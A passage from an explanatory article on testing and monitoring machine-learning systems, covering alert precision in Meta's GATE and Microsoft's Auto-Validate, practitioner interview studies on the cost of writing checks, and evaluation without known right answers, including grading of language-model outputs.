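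2. **Group features that move together.** GATE uses about a month of summaries to find correlated features and puts each feature in one group. At the streaming company, minutes listened today, this week and this month would probably belong together.
3. **Measure how unusual each group is.** GATE expresses each of the six numbers as a distance from its average over the previous seven days, in standard deviations. It ignores whether the change was up or down and averages the distances within each group. A day is now a row of numbers, six for each group.
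4. **Compare the day with past days.** GATE finds the earlier days whose rows are most similar, leaving out days on which the model is known to have failed. If the average distance to them is too large, it raises an alert.

The grouping prevents one erratic feature from causing an alert. Suppose the streaming company has a group of 30 listening features, and on a normal day each is about 0.8 standard deviations from its own average. If one jumps to 15 standard deviations and the rest stay normal, the average deviation for the group rises to about 1.3, but if a fault moves all 30 to 15, it rises to 15.

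The same averaging could hide a real fault in a single feature, and Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues say an engineering bug typically breaks just one. The model may be unaffected if it can get the same information from the other 29 features. But if it relies most on the broken feature, the fault would matter, and GATE could still miss it because it gives every feature in a group equal weight.

The old method could send a separate alert for every feature, while GATE gives each dataset a single score per day and so can raise at most one alert a day for it. This change alone probably accounts for some of the relief for engineers. To find the cause of an alert, they can look at which groups were most unusual and then at the features in those groups.

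In one case, grouping features helped engineers find out why a model had been doing badly for several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of unusual features was useless. Many features in the most unusual group had names related to audio, which led the engineers to a bug involving sound.

### The test on Instagram data

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each with at least 20,000 features. Each dataset covered about a month in summer 2022, one starting in June and the other in July. The models predicted whether a user would click on a recommended photo or video.

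To determine on which days an alert would have been right, the researchers counted a day as a failure if the model's prediction error rose too far above its weekly average, if its predicted probabilities no longer matched how often people clicked, or if clicks fell sharply. They set three levels of severity, and an engineer confirmed that the failures needed fixing. Depending on the severity level, 17% to 33% of days in the June dataset were failures, as were 44% to 59% of days in the July dataset.

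For each method, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 90% of the failures and measured the precision there. They compared GATE with an earlier method by Redyuk and colleagues, which also compares each day's statistics with those of similar past days, but doesn't group features or adjust for recent trends. GATE had the highest precision on both the June and July data, though other methods sometimes matched it. Its precision was 2.9 times that of the earlier method on the June data and 1.3 times on the July data, which average to the 2.1-fold gain the researchers report.

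This figure doesn't compare GATE with the alert that engineers had silenced. The closest comparison is with the completeness method that the researchers had adapted. At the two milder severity levels in the June data, GATE had about twice the precision of every other method, including that one. But the adapted version was probably better than the original alert, because it combined all the features into one daily score and gave less weight to features that are usually mostly empty.

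The gain was smaller in July partly because the model failed so often. A system that raised an alert every day would have caught all the failures, with a precision of 44% to 59%. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so there was little room for a gain much above twofold. On a broader measure that averages precision over many thresholds, GATE scored about 10% lower than the earlier method on the July data.

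The June results depend on very few failures. At the strictest level, failures make up 17% of the month, or about five days. Catching four of the five gives a recall of 80%, so a method must catch all five to reach 90%. Its precision therefore depends on how low the threshold must go to catch the least obvious failure, and one odd day could change the result considerably.

The researchers also chose each threshold after seeing which days had failed. A team using GATE has to set the threshold in advance, so it may get lower recall or more false alarms. GATE needs some history, and its alerts seemed almost random in the first week.

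If a model failed less often, the precision of its alerts (the share that are real) would be lower. Suppose a system catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good days. If 17% of days are failures, about 79% of its alerts will be real. If 1% are, about 15% will be. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues say that most of Meta's models fail on no more than one day in seven, but this could mean anything from once a week to once a year.

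They also write that GATE reduced alert fatigue among on-call engineers, but they don't give the number of alerts before and after or say whether anyone silenced the new ones. The test shows that GATE ranked days better than the other methods did, but not that its precision was high enough for engineers to keep it switched on.

### False-alarm targets at Microsoft

Working with Microsoft's data, Tu, He and colleagues (2023) present a system in *Auto-Validate by-History* that starts from a target false-alarm rate and writes its own data checks to meet it. The target is 0.1% or even 0.01% for each column, because a company may have to check a very large number of columns. If it has 1,000 tables with 100 columns each and updates them daily, a rate of 0.1% means 100 false alarms a day, and 0.01% means ten.

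The system looks at how a column has behaved in past runs and considers many possible checks. For each one, it estimates the chance of a false alarm. One of its formulas holds for any stable distribution:

chance of a false alarm ≤ (standard deviation ÷ distance from the average to the limit)²

In the paper's example, a column is 90% complete on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% give a false-alarm rate of at most 4%, and limits of 80% and 100% give at most 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% would require a lower limit of about 58%, so the check would not detect a loss of almost a third of the data.

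For statistics such as completeness, Tu and colleagues therefore assume a bell curve, which allows much narrower limits of about 86.7% and 93.3% for the same target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But their formula treats the average and standard deviation as known. If the system estimated them from seven runs, the true false-alarm rate for this check would be about 2% under the t distribution, or 20 times the target. With 30 runs, it would be about 0.3%.

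To choose which checks to keep, the system then makes artificial copies of the column with typical faults, such as missing values, changed units or misspelled words, and tests which checks catch them. It repeatedly adds the check that catches the most new faults relative to the false alarms it adds, and stops before the total false alarms exceed the target. For example, if a table always has one row for each of the 50 US states, a check that the column has exactly 50 different values would catch many faults and never raise a false alarm as long as the table stayed the same.

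To measure false alarms, the researchers replayed 30 runs of each of 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production data, a total of 60,000 tests. They counted every alert as false because they assumed engineers would already have fixed any real problems. They inspected 100 of the columns by hand and found no faults, which supports this assumption. The measured false-alarm rate stayed below the target, probably because most of the formulas are conservative.

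The researchers had few records of real faults, so they measured recall by replacing a column with a similar one from elsewhere or by adding artificial errors. The system also detected all three real incidents that data engineers told them about. In one, a file that was usually about 4 kilobytes had grown to 21 kilobytes.

The reported precision doesn't tell an engineer what share of alerts would be real. The main test had 60,000 sound cases and 40,000 altered, faulty ones. An appendix instead treats precision as one minus the false-alarm rate, which would be 99.9% at the 0.1% target. At that false-alarm rate, if one file in 1,000 were broken and the system caught 90% of the broken files, precision would be 47%. This is far better than 15%, but about half the alerts would still be false.

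Tu and colleagues also tested data validation tools from Google and Amazon at the recommended settings. Both had high precision but low recall. The high precision seems to contradict *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021), an earlier paper from the same line of work, which found that such tools gave many false alarms on text columns and often needed human intervention. The two papers used different data and tests, and a tool's false-alarm rate depends heavily on its settings.

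An example from Google's tool limits the change in the share of any payment type to one percentage point. Suppose the streaming company applies this limit to a daily sample of 1,000 subscribers, of whom 70% on average pay by card. Differences between samples would exceed the limit by chance on about 63% of days, even if subscribers' payment habits had not changed. With 100,000 subscribers in each sample, this would almost never happen. A default limit that works for a large company could therefore be useless for a small one.

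Part of the method in the 2021 paper is now a feature of Azure Purview, a Microsoft product for managing data. The 2023 test used stored data, so no engineer had to respond to its alerts. The test can show that a system would have raised few false alarms, but not whether anyone would have acted on the correct alerts.

### What other companies report

Companies' reports on their own systems can't show how often teams switch checks off, because companies choose which systems to write about. They usually write when they have something new to present, and the failure of an older tool helps explain why they needed a new one. Meta's engineers described their silenced alerts in a paper about the replacement, and might never have published a paper about the alerts alone. Companies whose simple checks work well have little reason to write about them.

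*Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) describes a system at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, on a platform with about two million configurations. Bad data had caused many service crashes there. Staff had been writing text format rules by hand and had to rewrite them when the format changed. Like the streaming company's outdated 400-day limit, an old format rule rejects good data until someone corrects it.

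*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's own system and argues that errors in the input data can cancel out improvements in a model's speed and accuracy. The system compares new data with a written description of what each column should contain. When they don't match, it can suggest a change to the description, which helps if the data are fine and the description is out of date. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues write that both they and Google's researchers found that alerts based on large shifts in a feature's distribution gave too many false alarms, especially in datasets with many features.

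A real alert can still be very valuable. Tu and colleagues mention that the app install rate in Google's app store rose by 2% after Google fixed a single data fault in the store's recommendations. Finding one such fault could justify the time spent on many false alarms, but an engineer who has silenced the alerts will miss it.

In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues at Amazon also found that companies make too little use of data validation. They name a lack of automation as one of the main reasons, along with cultural, ethical and legal obstacles. Automating the checks would save engineers from writing each one by hand, but it also makes it easy to create thousands of them, each of which can raise false alarms.

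Lwakatare, Rånge and colleagues (2021), in *On the experiences of adopting automated data validation*, describe a team at an earlier stage. They worked with data scientists at a large telecommunications company whose model classified faults in returned equipment. The team decided against existing tools, partly because these depended on software it didn't use, and built a small prototype instead.

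Lwakatare and colleagues ran the prototype on two batches of training data. The batches shared 620 features, and the prototype found 163 new ones in the first batch and 257 in the second. About 34% of the records in the first batch and 23% in the second were duplicates. The researchers don't say how many of these findings needed action, so their results give no false-alarm rate. Many of the features came automatically from patterns in log files, so new ones may have been routine, but a separate alert for each would have produced 163 alerts from the first batch alone.

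The team wanted the prototype to show which records had failed a check, since a warning that a third of the records are duplicates doesn't show where they came from. Even with those records, a data scientist still had to trace the duplicates to their source. Better information can make false alarms easier to dismiss, even if it doesn't make them less frequent.

Lwakatare and colleagues wrote that most teams ignore data validation tools that don't meet certain requirements, and gave the example of a tool so slow that a team's data go out of date while it waits. They took this from an earlier paper about a tool at LinkedIn, not from their own work with the telecommunications company. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues cite the study as finding that most engineering teams ignore data validation alerts, but it is not a second case of engineers ignoring alerts because of false alarms.

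## What checks cost to write and maintain

Even a check that never raises a false alarm can use more resources than it saves. Someone has to write it and update it when the data or software changes, and a computer has to run it. In Meta's experience, this burden can't be separated from that of false alarms, but people who turn prototypes into products say more about it.

For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 such people in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Six worked at large companies and four in academia. The interviewees had a median of four years' experience, and all had worked on at least one ML system with real users. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and social media.

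### Replacing the person who looks at the data

All 13 practitioners built their first models in notebooks, where they ran the code one block at a time and saw each result before going on. An analyst at the streaming company might load the subscriber table, notice that "days since last login" is −1 in half the rows, and stop. The analyst has checked the data by eye, without writing any code to do it. The company later builds a pipeline, a program that runs every step from raw data to the Monday list unattended. Unless someone has written a check for negative numbers, the pipeline will process the −1 values without flagging them.

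Shome and colleagues list 23 changes that practitioners made when they moved from notebooks to pipelines. Some replaced visual inspection with data checks on value ranges, expected columns and the share of missing values. One practitioner's code handled flights, hotels and car rentals separately, so when the team added a feature to one category, they could test that the number of features in that category had risen by one.

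Other checks stop the pipeline. One practitioner wrote tests that halt it to keep bad figures off a reporting page. Another checked dates and features before training, to avoid paying for a run that was bound to fail. Checks like these need more care than warnings. If a public holiday causes the streaming company's pipeline to halt on a Sunday night, staff will have no list on Monday.

To test their code, two practitioners wrote programs that generate mock data. Practitioners acknowledged that such data can't match the scale and spread of real data. A generator also needs upkeep. If a streaming company introduces a student plan and nobody adds it to the generator, the tests will keep passing on records that no longer resemble the company's subscribers.

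Two practitioners ran drift trials, which test a model on data that change from week to week. One began with popular regions, then expanded to a whole country and then a continent. A third practitioner selected insurance claims by policy level, amount and disease to find cases the model couldn't handle.

Even with written checks, practitioners still compared a live model's predictions with those of previous weeks by eye. Two of them also kept two versions of the same file, a notebook for debugging and a script for the pipeline, which means copying every change from one to the other.

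Practitioners also described a trade-off between investing in tests and keeping up with technology, which they said shifts "every three or four years". Tests built around one framework or type of model may then need a lot of rework. A team can build thorough tests that may not last, or lighter ones that catch less but are easier to replace.

Shome and colleagues don't describe any team that dropped its tests for this reason, so this is better evidence that the worry exists than that it leads teams to drop tests. The worry also applies to some checks more than others. A rule that "days since last login" can't be negative will still work after any change of model, but a stored file of expected churn scores won't.

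### Is the missing work a debt?

"Technical debt" is work that a team puts off and must do later, usually along with extra work caused by the delay. Shome and colleagues call the checks missing from a notebook "oversight debt". Nobody notices that these checks are missing while someone is watching each step, but the team has to write them once that person stops. Shome and colleagues argue that this debt comes from the notebook format rather than from bad practice, and that teams can't avoid it. They also warn that a company that budgets only for tidying up the code may underestimate the work, because the new checks often cost more than the tidying.

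Several practitioners described writing a check for something they used to inspect themselves. This shows that the work exists, but 13 interviews are too few to show how much of it there is. The study reports no hours, so it can't establish whether the checks take more time than the tidying.

The interviews also don't show that the debt is unavoidable. Programmers can write checks in a notebook from the start, and *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* catalogues many that they have written. The interview study also has no comparison group of people who built prototypes without notebooks. If those people also inspect their data by eye, the debt comes from prototyping in general. Everyone in the sample had worked on a system that reached users, so the interviews reveal less about teams whose systems never did.

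### Who can write the check, and whose job it is

A team may have time to write a check but nobody who knows how. For *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), Haakman, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 17 people at the bank ING. The bank's checklist for evaluating models included unit and integration tests, but some projects didn't run them systematically. A data scientist who worked on financial crime said that data scientists don't always have testing skills, and that it was hard to decide how many errors to allow a model.

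Training could solve the first problem but not the second, because the bank has to decide how many honest customers it is willing to investigate for each money launderer it catches.

Haakman and colleagues conclude that automated testing is not part of practitioners' skill set, but they base this broad claim on one data scientist's remark. Their interviewees also described other work that took up their time. One manager said that people spent 70% of their time writing documents to show that their code complied with the rules. Some teams built a prototype in one programming language and handed it to engineers who rewrote it in another, so any unit tests for the prototype would need rewriting too. Teams also built their own monitoring dashboards because each model needed different measures, and they lacked the time to make the dashboards usable by others. As a result, ING was paying for similar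 work several times. Staff told the researchers that the bank was investing heavily in better processes, so some of this may have changed.

Some checks go unwritten because nobody thinks writing them is their job. Before their meta-summary, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022). The teams that built models almost always measured accuracy but usually didn't feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness, since they had seldom received requirements for these. Several said their responsibility ended once they had delivered an accurate model. At several organisations, the team in charge of the product had not planned to test the whole system either. Some companies left this to quality assurance departments that had never tested an ML product.

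Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected data from their live systems that they could use for monitoring. Interviewees blamed the difficulty of the work and a lack of standard processes, automation and awareness. Nahar and colleagues could interview only one person at some organisations, so they may have missed checks that another team ran. Their findings on responsibility match those at Google. A task that takes an hour can go undone for years if two teams each expect the other to do it.

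### What tests cost to run

Of the demands of testing, practitioners mention computing time most readily, and 78% of Cannavale and colleagues' respondents agreed that thorough testing takes a lot of computing power. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* reports a survey emailed to 5,007 contributors to 47 open-source projects that test their code automatically after each change. It received 155 replies (3.1%). About 63% of respondents said that, compared with other projects, ML projects often or always have longer builds (the automatic runs that set up the software and test it), and 62% said that they often or always have lower test coverage.

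Respondents blamed long builds on complicated tests, model training, the need for more computing power and the number of other packages to install. When asked what makes ML code hard to test, they most often mentioned results that vary between runs (32 mentions, compared with 11 for long running times). One respondent described a choice between paying for larger processors and testing less. Another wrote that much ML code is temporary and experimental, so setting up automatic tests for it would take a lot of work.

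Only four survey respondents mentioned greater maintenance effort when asked how continuous integration differs in ML projects. Maintenance may still take a lot of work, since someone who finds tests equally tiresome to maintain in all software would have no reason to bring it up. The respondents had also all contributed to projects that kept their automatic tests, so the survey left out teams that had given up on them.

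*Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) measured the running time of 269,930 builds from 107 open-source projects. The longest 18% of builds, which took at least 39 minutes each, accounted for 80% of the total build time. About 39% of these long builds failed, so developers often waited more than half an hour before learning that they had to fix something and start again.

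Projects that provide ML frameworks and infrastructure accounted for 98% of the longest builds. Projects that use existing ML libraries had the shortest typical builds. The streaming company's churn model belongs to the second group, and a check for negative numbers takes a fraction of a second, so computing time is probably a poor explanation for the model's missing checks.

Survey respondents recommended caching, which stores files and results for the next build to reuse, as a way to speed up builds. But in their measurements, Huang and colleagues found little or no association between caching and whether a build was among the longest. Projects may adopt caching because their builds are slow, however, which would hide any benefit.

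### What is special to machine learning

Programmers outside machine learning skip tests for many of the same reasons. Swillus, Hoda and Zaidman (2026), in *On the emergence of testing strategies*, interviewed 19 software developers from various industries about why they do or don't test. Developers avoided testing when it didn't seem worthwhile or was too hard to start. The first tests take the most work, because someone has to set up the tools and perhaps reorganise the code. After that, colleagues can copy and adapt existing tests. Developers also considered how long a project would last and whether they would have to maintain it.

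Maintaining tests was a familiar problem too. A small change to a program can make so many tests fail that they get in the way of further work. Rules requiring a certain amount of testing didn't always help, because developers who saw no point in them sometimes wrote useless tests to comply.

Machine learning seems to add some work of its own. An ordinary test usually needs updating after someone changes the program, but a data check may need updating when customers change their habits, even if the code stays the same. Many checks also need a limit that someone has to choose and later defend, and after that person leaves, the team can lose track of why it was chosen. The people who build models may also have less training in testing, and Swillus and colleagues note that developers who have worked only on ML may not know about unit tests.

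None of these studies measures how much of the effort of writing and maintaining tests is specific to ML. The interviewers asked different questions of different people, and none compared the hours that ML teams and other teams spend on tests. The closest comparison is the modest gap in test coverage between medium-sized ML projects and similar projects without ML.

### When a check pays for itself

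Whether a check is worth its cost depends heavily on how long the team will use it:

net hours saved = months in use × (hours saved per month − hours of upkeep per month) − hours to write

The studies give no real figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a data check at the streaming company takes 12 hours to write, including the time to agree on its limits, and one hour a month to maintain. Without it, staff would spend 18 hours every six months repairing a data fault, so the check saves an average of three hours of repairs a month.

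| Months in use | Hours spent | Hours saved | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | −10 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| 36 | 48 | 108 | 60 |

The check breaks even after 12 ÷ (3 − 1) = 6 months. It saves 60 hours on a product that lasts three years but wastes 10 hours on a prototype that the company drops after a month. The 10-hour figure understates the loss, because the analyst working on a prototype is looking at the data anyway.

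When a project starts, nobody knows how long it will last. Suppose a prototype has a 50% chance of becoming a three-year product, and a check written on the first day saves a net 60 hours if it does and wastes 10 if it doesn't. Writing the check on the first day then saves 25 hours on average. Waiting a month to see whether the prototype survives saves 29, because the team loses two hours of benefit if it survives but wastes nothing if it doesn't. Writing the check on the first day is better only if the chance of survival is above 83%.

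Waiting can therefore be sensible, as long as the team does write the check later, but the work may take longer by then. Suppose the analyst has moved on and a colleague needs 18 hours to work out what the data should look like, which includes six additional hours as interest on the "oversight debt". Writing the check at once is then the better choice if the chance of survival is above 56%.

The same calculation shows when a change of technology matters. This check would still be well worth having if the company had to rewrite it from scratch every three years. But suppose a set of drift trials takes 200 hours to build and saves six hours a month after upkeep. The trials would need about 33 months to save the time spent building them. If the technology changed after three years, the company would be only 16 hours ahead and would have to build the trials again.

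Upkeep can also take so long that a check saves no time overall, however quickly it was written. If the check raises two false alarms a month and each takes an hour to investigate, its monthly upkeep rises from one hour to three, which is as much time as the check saves. Shome and colleagues leave open whether AI coding agents could take over writing checks. If an agent cut the writing time from 12 hours to two, the check would break even after a month with one hour of monthly upkeep, but would never break even with three.

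A calculation in hours leaves out some benefits. Swillus and colleagues warn against reducing testing to costs and benefits, partly because tests give developers the confidence to change code. Average savings can also obscure rare, expensive errors. A practitioner in *It Comes in Notebooks* recalled a change to a database query that could have caused damage of "close to millions of euros". Preventing one such error would pay for many checks, and the company added automatic alerts afterwards.

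The hours spent and the hours saved may also belong to different teams. If the streaming company's model team writes and maintains the check while the marketing team avoids the repairs, the company saves 60 hours over three years but the model team loses 48. Unless a manager counts both teams' hours, the model team has little reason to write the check.

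## Testing without a known right answer

Even a team with the time to write a check may not know what the right output is. In the survey by Cannavale and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that reliable test oracles, or ways to tell whether an output is correct, are lacking. This can mean three things. When a bank's model approves a loan, the bank learns only years later whether the borrower repaid it. When the model rejects an applicant, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. And if the bank uses a language model to summarise complaints, two managers can disagree about whether a summary is good.

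### Answers that come late or never

A response that hasn't arrived yet can be mistaken for a "no". *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), a paper from Twitter, describes advertising models that keep learning from fresh data because people's behaviour shifts with the seasons and with each campaign. The newest records are incomplete because people may respond to an ad after a long and random delay. Suppose 2% of viewers eventually respond, half of them within an hour. Records that are an hour old would show a response rate of 1%, and a model trained on them with missing responses labelled "no" would learn to predict half the true rate.

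The travel website Booking.com finds out late whether some of its predictions were right, and never finds out about others. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2019) describes lessons from about 150 models that the company put into use, and *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) explains the company's monitoring in more detail. One model predicts whether a customer will leave a review, which nobody can know until after the stay. Another predicts whether a customer will make a special request. The site uses this prediction while people browse, but they can only make a request when they book, so the site never learns the right answer for those who leave without booking.

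Accuracy, precision and recall all require answers, so the company looks at the scores alone. It draws a histogram of them, called a response distribution chart. For a model that sorts customers into two groups, the ideal chart has one peak at 0 and one at 1, with heights that match the sizes of the groups. Other shapes suggest particular faults:

- A single smooth hump in the middle suggests that the model can't tell the groups apart, either because it is too simple or because the data don't contain the answer.
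- One extreme spike suggests a fault in the inputs, such as a feature on the wrong scale.
- A jagged chart suggests that the model is too sparse, relying on very few inputs.

The chart needs only a few predictions and includes customers who never book. For instance, if the streaming company's "days since last login" field filled with −1, the churn scores might bunch together, and the chart could show this weeks before anyone's renewal date. Mavridis and colleagues write that the method reveals defects very early, but they don't say how many it found or how often it flagged a sound model.

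They acknowledge that the chart can't prove or disprove a model's quality, and that it doesn't work for models that estimate a quantity or rank items. The chart shows how many customers got each score, but not whether the right customers got them. Suppose the churn model gives 300 subscribers a score near 1 and 9,700 a score near 0. If a programming error then attached every score to the wrong subscriber, the chart would look the same.

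A good model can also produce a chart that looks bad. Only 1.55% of the KKBox subscribers on automatic renewal left. If nothing in the data distinguished them beforehand from those who stayed, the best possible model would score everyone in that group at about 0.02, and the chart would have no second peak.

The company could measure accuracy on the customers who do book, but they may differ from the rest. To check for this, Mavridis and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict, from the same inputs, whether the right answer is known for a customer. If even a simple model predicts this well, accuracy on the known group is a poor estimate of accuracy on the others. If a bank tried this on its approved and rejected applicants, the second model would probably predict well, since the bank used those inputs to choose between them. Statistical corrections exist, but their guarantees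 depend on strong assumptions.

Booking.com makes its final decision about a model with a randomised trial, which gives the new version to customers chosen by chance. The trial doesn't require a right answer for each prediction, because the company compares results such as the share of visitors who book. Bernardi and colleagues found that a more accurate model did not necessarily bring in more business, so the trial also measures an effect that accuracy would miss.

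### When the recorded answers may be wrong

Axis Communications, a Swedish camera company, develops software that counts people in places such as shopping centres. The number of people in a picture is a fact, but the test data contain that fact only if someone labelled the picture correctly. For a model that answers yes or no, with labelling errors unrelated to the model's own:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − label error rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × label error rate

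If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. A model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score higher than the perfect one.

In *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022), four researchers and four Axis practitioners searched the research literature for help with testing. They wrote down 12 questions and ranked how to test the dataset highest. That question included how to find mislabelled data, whether the data covered enough situations, and whether splitting the data into training and test sets had introduced a bias. The group took 180 studies from three earlier reviews, marked 35 as possibly relevant to this question, and kept five after a closer reading.

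Axis could not use any of the five directly. One proposed mutation testing, which means planting faults in the training data or program and counting how many the test data expose. Another measured "surprise", or how differently a neural network's internal units respond to a test picture than to the training pictures. This can reveal situations missing from the training data, but it can't show whether a label is right. The group found no suitable technique for identifying wrong labels.

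The practitioners doubted that the methods would scale. Researchers had tried several of them on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Axis has datasets of 100,000 to 10 million images, and a full HD image has about 2,000 times as many pixels as one in CIFAR-10. Another team at Axis tried using the surprise measure to decide what data to collect, but chose a different method, partly because the calculation couldn't handle so much data.

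Researchers may still have had methods that would help other companies, despite the lack of a perfect match here. Song and colleagues excluded methods that don't work on images, including format checks that might suit the streaming company's tables. They also relied on reviews from 2019 and 2020, so they missed newer work. But the case shows that a team can search seriously for a check and still not have one.

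### When people disagree about what is good

Engineers who build on language models often start with ordinary unit tests and soon find that the model's answer can change from run to run. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 engineers who were adding AI assistants to products, 14 of them at Microsoft. One engineer ran each test ten times and counted it as passed if seven runs succeeded.

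This rule tolerates a lot of errors. If the runs are independent, an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time passes such a test 88% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time passes 38% of the time. The rule also causes false alarms. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time passes a single test almost 99% of the time, but with 100 such tests, at least one fails in about 72% of rounds even if nothing has changed.

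Other engineers kept spreadsheets with hundreds of example inputs, each with several acceptable outputs. They had to update the spreadsheets by hand whenever they changed the model or the prompt (the written instructions the model receives). One engineer's company paid outside workers to label about 10,000 responses.

Some teams stopped running these tests because they took too much computing, which is hardly a concern for a check on the churn data. One engineer estimated that a single test cost one or two cents. At two cents, running 500 tests ten times each would cost $100 per round. Another engineer's company said to stop automating tests because of the cost, and a third engineer had to suspend tests because they were slowing down the live product.

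*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a later Microsoft study, measured how common some of these difficulties were. The researchers interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 replied and 182 answered the questions on language models. About 77% reported manual effort in evaluation, and 36% said that proper evaluation was lacking. One interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" and that it had led to many arguments.

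Half of the respondents (50.6%) had tried grading by another language model. Nahar and colleagues counted all of them as adopters, including the 3.3% who found it useless. Although 65.6% reported that such grading was unreliable, it could still be useful because some teams used the model for a first pass and had people review its grades.

### Nineteen practitioners and their results

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, studied teams that mostly lacked Microsoft's resources. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people working on products built on language models, at organizations ranging from fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. The products included a system for clinical notes, voice assistants for cars and a creative writing tool. Most teams used another company's model, so they could change its instructions but not the model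 itself.

Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging by feel. Only three could explain fairly clearly what they did. The developer of the writing tool had the most orderly method, a huge spreadsheet with marks out of ten for how much each line sounded like the character, though the marks were still one person's opinion.

Seventeen collected feedback from users, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though several doubted its value. In legal research, for example, a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible mistakes the system made. Users can also disagree with developers about what counts as a bug. At one company, technical staff watching a trial saw the model do something only roughly related to the request and called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

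Fifteen worked with experts, such as lawyers who checked legal accuracy. Thirteen tried automated tests, but only three had a language model grade the output, and nobody ran a broad set of public benchmarks on a live product.

Much of the work went into deciding what to measure. Fourteen people described turning vague aims into criteria, such as defining "useful" as saving money or improving quality. At one company, designers, managers and engineers discovered they had been talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents support an answer, because it was the criterion they objected to least. Ten people had to campaign within their companies for time and money for evaluation, and only six described documenting their methods for later use.

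Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Some results were too vague to act on. One team believed a tester who said its chatbot was patronizing, but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's persona, instructions or reply length.

A precise score can be just as hard to act on, because a low one could come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the step that finds documents for it, or several of these together. If six parts of a system each have three options, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

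Teams failed to act on other results because nobody had decided what to do with them. An employee at the company that chose groundedness asked what would happen if the score was 0.5. The best answer was that the team would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could stop the product. Another practitioner said that when findings arrived late in development, colleagues chose to release the product anyway and deal with the problems later. Better tools for tracing faults would not have helped in either case.

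The figure of 17 counts people who described such difficulties. It doesn't mean that their teams never changed anything, and several interviewees did revise their prompts after feedback. The interviews also can't show how often a result led to no change, because the researchers didn't track what companies did with any of their results.

van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a bad habit. A person can notice a patronizing tone that nobody had thought to test for, which supports their view. But the interviews record what people thought of their checks, not how many faults the checks caught.

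Some of the trouble may also be avoidable. One practitioner listed the outcomes to prevent, turned these into requirements and linked every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed what had gone wrong. The researchers recommend such planning, along with brief written records and changing one thing at a time. In the example with six parts, changing one at a time would take 12 trials instead of 728 but would miss improvements that depend on two changes together.

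*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports similar habits from interviews with five practitioners, whose products included a banking chatbot and a tool for summarizing calls. When colleagues or early users found a case that failed, the team would add a rule to the prompt and quickly test it. One person had spent two months adjusting prompts before the team settled for what it had.

The interviewees' test sets were often informal lists. Some sorted questions by difficulty, and others covered irrelevant requests, abusive language or things a client had forbidden, such as mentioning a competitor. The researchers built a tool that adds each failure to a permanent test set. In a trial with 16 people, it led to larger test sets and more detailed prompts than a simpler tool did. Five interviews are too few to show how common informal lists are, and the researchers were looking for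 problems that their tool might solve.

The three studies below asked different questions, so the rows give a rough picture of each group rather than a trend.

| Study | Human review | Grading by a model | Formal or automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024 | 76.6% reported manual effort | 50.6% had tried it | 29.6% had tried automatic evaluation on a schedule |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 74% of 31 systems | 52% of 31 systems | 5 of 20 case studies had a benchmark |
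| van der Maden and colleagues, 2026 | 17 of 19 collected user feedback; 15 consulted experts | 3 of 19 | 13 of 19 tried automated tests |

Van der Maden and colleagues misquote these figures. They write that Microsoft's teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation. In the original, 76.6% is a share of respondents, not of effort, and 36.3% is the share who said proper evaluation was missing.

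In Pan and colleagues' study, five of the case-study teams had a benchmark. Four assembled it from existing material such as support tickets, and one wrote it from scratch with experts. Testing was easier for teams with coding agents because they could run the code and its tests. For other language model products, the right answer can be disputed or can become known only late. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

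### People and models as graders

When no right answer is known, a team can have people check a sample of the outputs, but a small sample easily misses rare errors. In two of Pan and colleagues' case studies, experts checked the answers that a grading model scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the streaming company checks 10,000 complaint summaries a week this way, and the model grades 9,000 with high confidence, though 90 of those summaries are wrong. If staff reread a random 2% of the 9,000, they will find about two of the 90 errors a week on average, and none in about one week in six.

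Privacy rules kept some developers at Microsoft from seeing what business customers typed or what the model replied. People's standards also shift as they see more outputs, so a reviewer might pass a summary on Monday and fail it on Friday. Lee and Kahng, following earlier researchers, call this problem "criteria drift".

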